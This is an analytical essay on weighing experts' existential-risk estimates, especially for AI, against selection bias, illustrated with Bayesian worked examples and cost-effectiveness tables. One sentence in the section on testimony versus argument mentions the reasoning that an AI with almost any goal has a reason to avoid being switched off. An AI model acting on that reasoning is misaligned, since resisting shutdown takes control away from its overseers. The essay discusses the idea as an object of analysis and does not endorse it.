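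The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. A belief's origin does matter when it is evidence of how reliable the belief is. If someone with good eyesight saw the cat on the mat from a few feet away, it is probably there. To infer that a belief is false, however, we would need to know it came from an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs more often than true ones.

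Klement notes that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. Its warnings about rare dangers would be right much less often. If 10 of 1,000 proposed threats are real and the toy answers yes to a random half, it will flag roughly 5 real threats and 495 harmless ones. Only 1% of its warnings are correct, the same as the share of proposed threats that are real, so a random warning doesn't change the probability that a threat is real. A warning from specialists could lower that probability only if they were more likely to warn about harmless threats than real ones, and it is hard to see why they would be.

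The origin of a belief also matters when someone cites the belief as evidence. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who cites the signatures as evidence is arguing that the best explanation for so many informed people believing in the danger is that it is real. A critic can fairly reply that selection also explains the signatures. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the signatories included academics, politicians and others who do not share technology executives' interests. This answers the objection about commercial motives but not the one about selection, because all of the signatories chose to sign.

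None of this applies to an argument that a reader can check. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still give a sound argument. Most real cases combine testimony and argument. Anyone can confirm that a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war implies a 57% risk over 85 years, whatever Hellman's motives, but accepting the 1% requires some trust in his judgement. A reader can likewise follow the reasoning that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but will find it much harder to judge how likely engineers are to prevent this.

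Researchers' bias can provide one legitimate reason to doubt a danger. If able people who are highly motivated to prove a danger have searched for decades and found only loose arguments, their failure is some evidence that the danger is small. Suppose they would have a 60% chance of finding strong evidence if the danger were real, and a 10% chance of seeming to find it if it weren't. Their failure would then lower the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 5%. A critic who argues this way has to read the specialists' evidence to know whether they failed. The argument is also weaker for technologies that don't exist yet, since strong evidence might be unavailable even if the danger were real.

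### What a biased expert's word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks a risk has a 10% chance of being serious and asks an alarm-prone expert, who says "serious" for 95% of serious risks and 80% of the rest. Of 1,000 such risks, 100 are serious. The expert calls 95 of those serious, along with 720 of the other 900, so a warning raises the probability only to about 12% (95 of 815). The expert calls the remaining 5 serious risks and 180 others "not serious", so reassurance lowers the probability to about 3% (5 of 185).

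The table compares this expert with three others. In each case the outsider starts at 10%.

| Expert | Says "serious" when it is | Says "serious" when it is not | Probability after "serious" | Probability after "not serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Alarm-prone | 95% | 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| Very alarm-prone | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Complacent | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

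A warning from the alarm-prone expert has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, compared with 4 for the balanced expert. Reassurances from these two experts are equally informative, and a reassurance from the very alarm-prone expert is more informative than either. An expert's warnings would provide no evidence only if they were exactly as common for harmless risks as for serious ones, in which case the probability that the risk is serious would stay at 10% after a warning.

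Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out biased advice, even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a recommendation from a neutral adviser cannot.

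For example, suppose a minister will fund precautions if the chance that a risk is serious is above 1%, and initially puts that chance at 10%. The minister would fund them whatever the balanced expert said, so there is no point in asking. But reassurance from the very alarm-prone expert would lower the probability to 0.6%, and the minister would save the money. Another minister, who starts at the same 10% but acts only above 50%, would not be swayed by the balanced expert either, but would act on a warning from the complacent one.

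Statements that go against a person's usual leanings deserve extra weight. Ord, who put total existential risk at one in six, later judged that the risk from climate change had fallen. In the other direction, Swoboda and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI and who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers.

But journalists also filter what the public hears, because out of thousands of AI researchers they report the ones who change their minds. If 100 complacent experts independently judge a harmless risk, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. An outsider who learns only that someone in such a group raised the alarm should raise their probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 15%, rather than to the 69% that a warning from one expert chosen in advance would justify.

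A leader may also have to choose between an adviser who knows more and one who shares the leader's aims. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find that as the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may at first do best to drop the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser instead. A biased specialist can therefore be worth keeping if the bias is not too large.

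### Choosing between a specialist and a sceptic

Outsiders rarely know how often an expert gives false alarms. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence outsiders can use to choose between experts who disagree: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree with it, its credentials, its interests, and its track record.

Counting the experts on each side can be misleading. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert was just as likely to follow the first when the claim was false as when it was true. A guru's devoted followers are as reliable as the guru, but agreement from a thousand of them provides no more evidence than agreement from one. If ten alarm-prone experts independently call a risk serious, an initial probability of 10% should rise to 38%, but it should rise only to 12% if nine of them are repeating the tenth. Scientists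 who check one another's reasons fall somewhere between these cases.

Goldman also suggests that if one expert rebuts every point and the other cannot reply, an outsider can take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, even without following the details. This test is less reliable when far more people work on one side of a question, as in the debate about AI risk.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen better drugs to test, but a gap that large is a good reason to discount their favourable studies and take notice of their unfavourable ones. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to spot, because the colleagues who could vouch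 for an expert share it.

Goldman suggests that past success may be the best guide to which experts outsiders should trust. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city will be able to check on the day. Extinction forecasts can't build up a similar record. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to check them, and survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence against a forecast of a 3% chance of extinction by then. Outsiders therefore have to rely on experts' forecasts on related questions, which have a mixed record. AI specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but the security experts in the Lugar survey expected far more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than actually did.

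Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so their opinions provide little support for a claim. If he is right, both their reassurances and their warnings are weak evidence, and an outsider's hunch is no better, since outsiders have the same biases.

### Whether the sceptic passes the same test

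Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to discount people who disagree with us on the grounds that they are biased. At a school music contest, a listener can discount a father's opinion that his own son played best. A juror can discount an expert witness because a lawyer searched for someone who would help the case, even if the witness reasons well. Selection among risk specialists resembles the expert witness example.

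A fair critic should also look for anything that might offset the bias. In Ballantyne's version of the contest, the father is a professional judge with special training in avoiding favouritism. A risk specialist might similarly have spent years arguing with critics or have a good record as a forecaster. Ballantyne doubts that people usually look for such things in their opponents, because they tend to assume that they are objective themselves and that anyone who disagrees must have been misled.

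The critic must also be free of the same bias, or the strategy will undermine the critic's own position. Many sceptics about existential risk are not clearly free of it, because they also selected themselves by choosing other work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, notes that career selection could lower AI researchers' estimates of the danger. Some also have money at stake. A sceptic with no connection to AI may have stopped listening at the first unconvincing step in the argument, and so never heard the replies to that objection.

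Introspection is a poor way for researchers to find out whether they are biased. Ballantyne reviews psychological research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which does not detect most biases. He compares this to flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a pilot short of oxygen can make bad calculations that seem good to her. A pilot who knows this should trust her fuel calculations less until she has checked an oxygen detector. Arguing against one's own opinion is also an unreliable check, because people who try it often become more convinced that they were right.

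Ballantyne concludes that people should be less confident in many of their controversial opinions. Lower confidence can raise a very small probability estimate by a much larger factor than it reduces a higher one. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.01%, then allows a 10% chance that bias has distorted that judgement and that the specialists' 3% is right. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 0.3%, a thirtyfold increase. A specialist who allows a 10% chance that the sceptic's original figure is right falls only from 3% to 2.7%.

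Giving the specialists a 10% chance of being right requires some reason to think they know something, such as their success in forecasting AI's progress. Otherwise, as a sceptic can reasonably object, anyone could raise a low estimate just by announcing a high one. But a sceptic who gives the specialists no chance of being right is claiming to be almost free of bias, which is a lot to claim on a subject where nobody can check.

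### What a discount leaves

Suppose an outsider decides that the AI specialists' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 is a hundred times too high. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the remaining 0.03% amounts to roughly 2.5 million expected deaths, or some 34,000 a year until 2100. If the 3% is instead 50,000 times too high, which is close to the typical overestimate in titotal's simulation, expected deaths fall to about 5,000, or fewer than 70 a year. These averages combine a very small chance that everybody dies with a near certainty that nobody dies from this cause.

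The last column of the table supposes that a programme costing $100 million would remove 1% of whatever risk there is.

| Cut to the 3% estimate | Remaining probability | Expected deaths | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 250 million | $40 |
| 100-fold | 0.03% | 2.5 million | $4,000 |
| 50,000-fold | 1 in 1.7 million | 5,000 | $2 million |

Discounting the specialists' estimates a hundredfold would be a severe judgement on them, but the programme would still save lives cheaply. After a 50,000-fold discount, it would be poor value for a charity, though governments of rich countries often spend more per life on safety than the programme would. The cost per life depends just as much on how well the programme works. If it removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, saving a life would cost $400,000 after the smaller discount and $200 million after the larger one.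 People who choose to work on a risk may also overestimate how well such programmes work.

Many people object that tiny, uncheckable probabilities should not steer decisions. Someone could invent a thousand threats, each with a 1 in 1.7 million chance of killing everyone, and each would have the same claim on public money. With numbers so small, nobody can be sure that a programme lowers the risk instead of raising it. But the size of the number is less of a problem than the lack of any way to check it. The chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will strike Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million, and few people think it foolish to look for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and calculate their paths.

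The objection is much weaker against a probability of 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. An outsider who gives each of the two discounts an even chance of being right would calculate about 1.25 million expected deaths. Ignoring the risk on these grounds therefore requires confidence in a very large discount, which is no easier to check than the specialists' estimate.

Thorstad's basic model counts future generations, and in it the value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and the survivors can expect a future worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1%, the same proportional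 cut raises the chance of survival by 0.01 points, but the expected future is worth 1,000 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Lowering the risk estimate equally for every century to correct for selection bias would therefore not change the value of such a cut.

In this model, a high estimate helps the case for action only if the danger is temporary, so that people who survive the next few centuries will be much safer. Thorstad thinks the danger is probably not temporary. For those who count only people alive today, a high estimate helps the case even if the danger lasts, because cutting a larger risk by a tenth saves more of those people.

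### Four ways to respond

An outsider who finds the specialists credible but biased can defer to them but lower their estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, relies on specialists with similar caution. Its organisers thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart. They also warned that experts who volunteer may be more worried than others, and that their probabilities may be less accurate than those of proven forecasters. If such experts exaggerate all the risks about equally, their ranking can still be useful. Anyone who needs the actual size of a risk has to decide how far to lower the estimates, and nobody has measured how large that correction should be.

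Readers with enough time can judge the arguments directly. Thorstad, a philosopher who shares many assumptions with the people he criticises, has examined particular estimates, beginning with Ord's figure for climate change. He thinks current existential risks are substantially lower than many leading effective altruists believe. Such criticism can show where an estimate goes wrong, which evidence about the estimator's motives cannot do. But few people can examine the technical details of AI, virology and nuclear strategy, and those who try may encounter only a filtered set of arguments.

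The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimates are speculation given false authority by being expressed as numbers. They accept that it may be too late to act by the time there is solid evidence, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Leaving the estimates out of policy would keep out any bias they contain, but it would not show that the risk is low, and governments would still have to decide which speculative dangers deserve attention. They could favour measures that are useful in any case, such as better computer security, though these may not be enough if the danger is large.

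People can also act on the concern without a number, as the signatories of the 2023 statement proposed. A superforecaster at 0.38% and a specialist at 10% could both have signed it. Their disagreement matters when someone has to set a budget, because a given amount of spending is justified only above some level of risk. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million and considers a $1 billion programme. If the programme would remove 1% of the risk, it is worth the money at any risk above about 1 in 830,000. If it would remove only a millionth of the risk, the risk has to be at least 1.2%, so the government needs to know whether the specialists or the superforecasters are closer to the truth.
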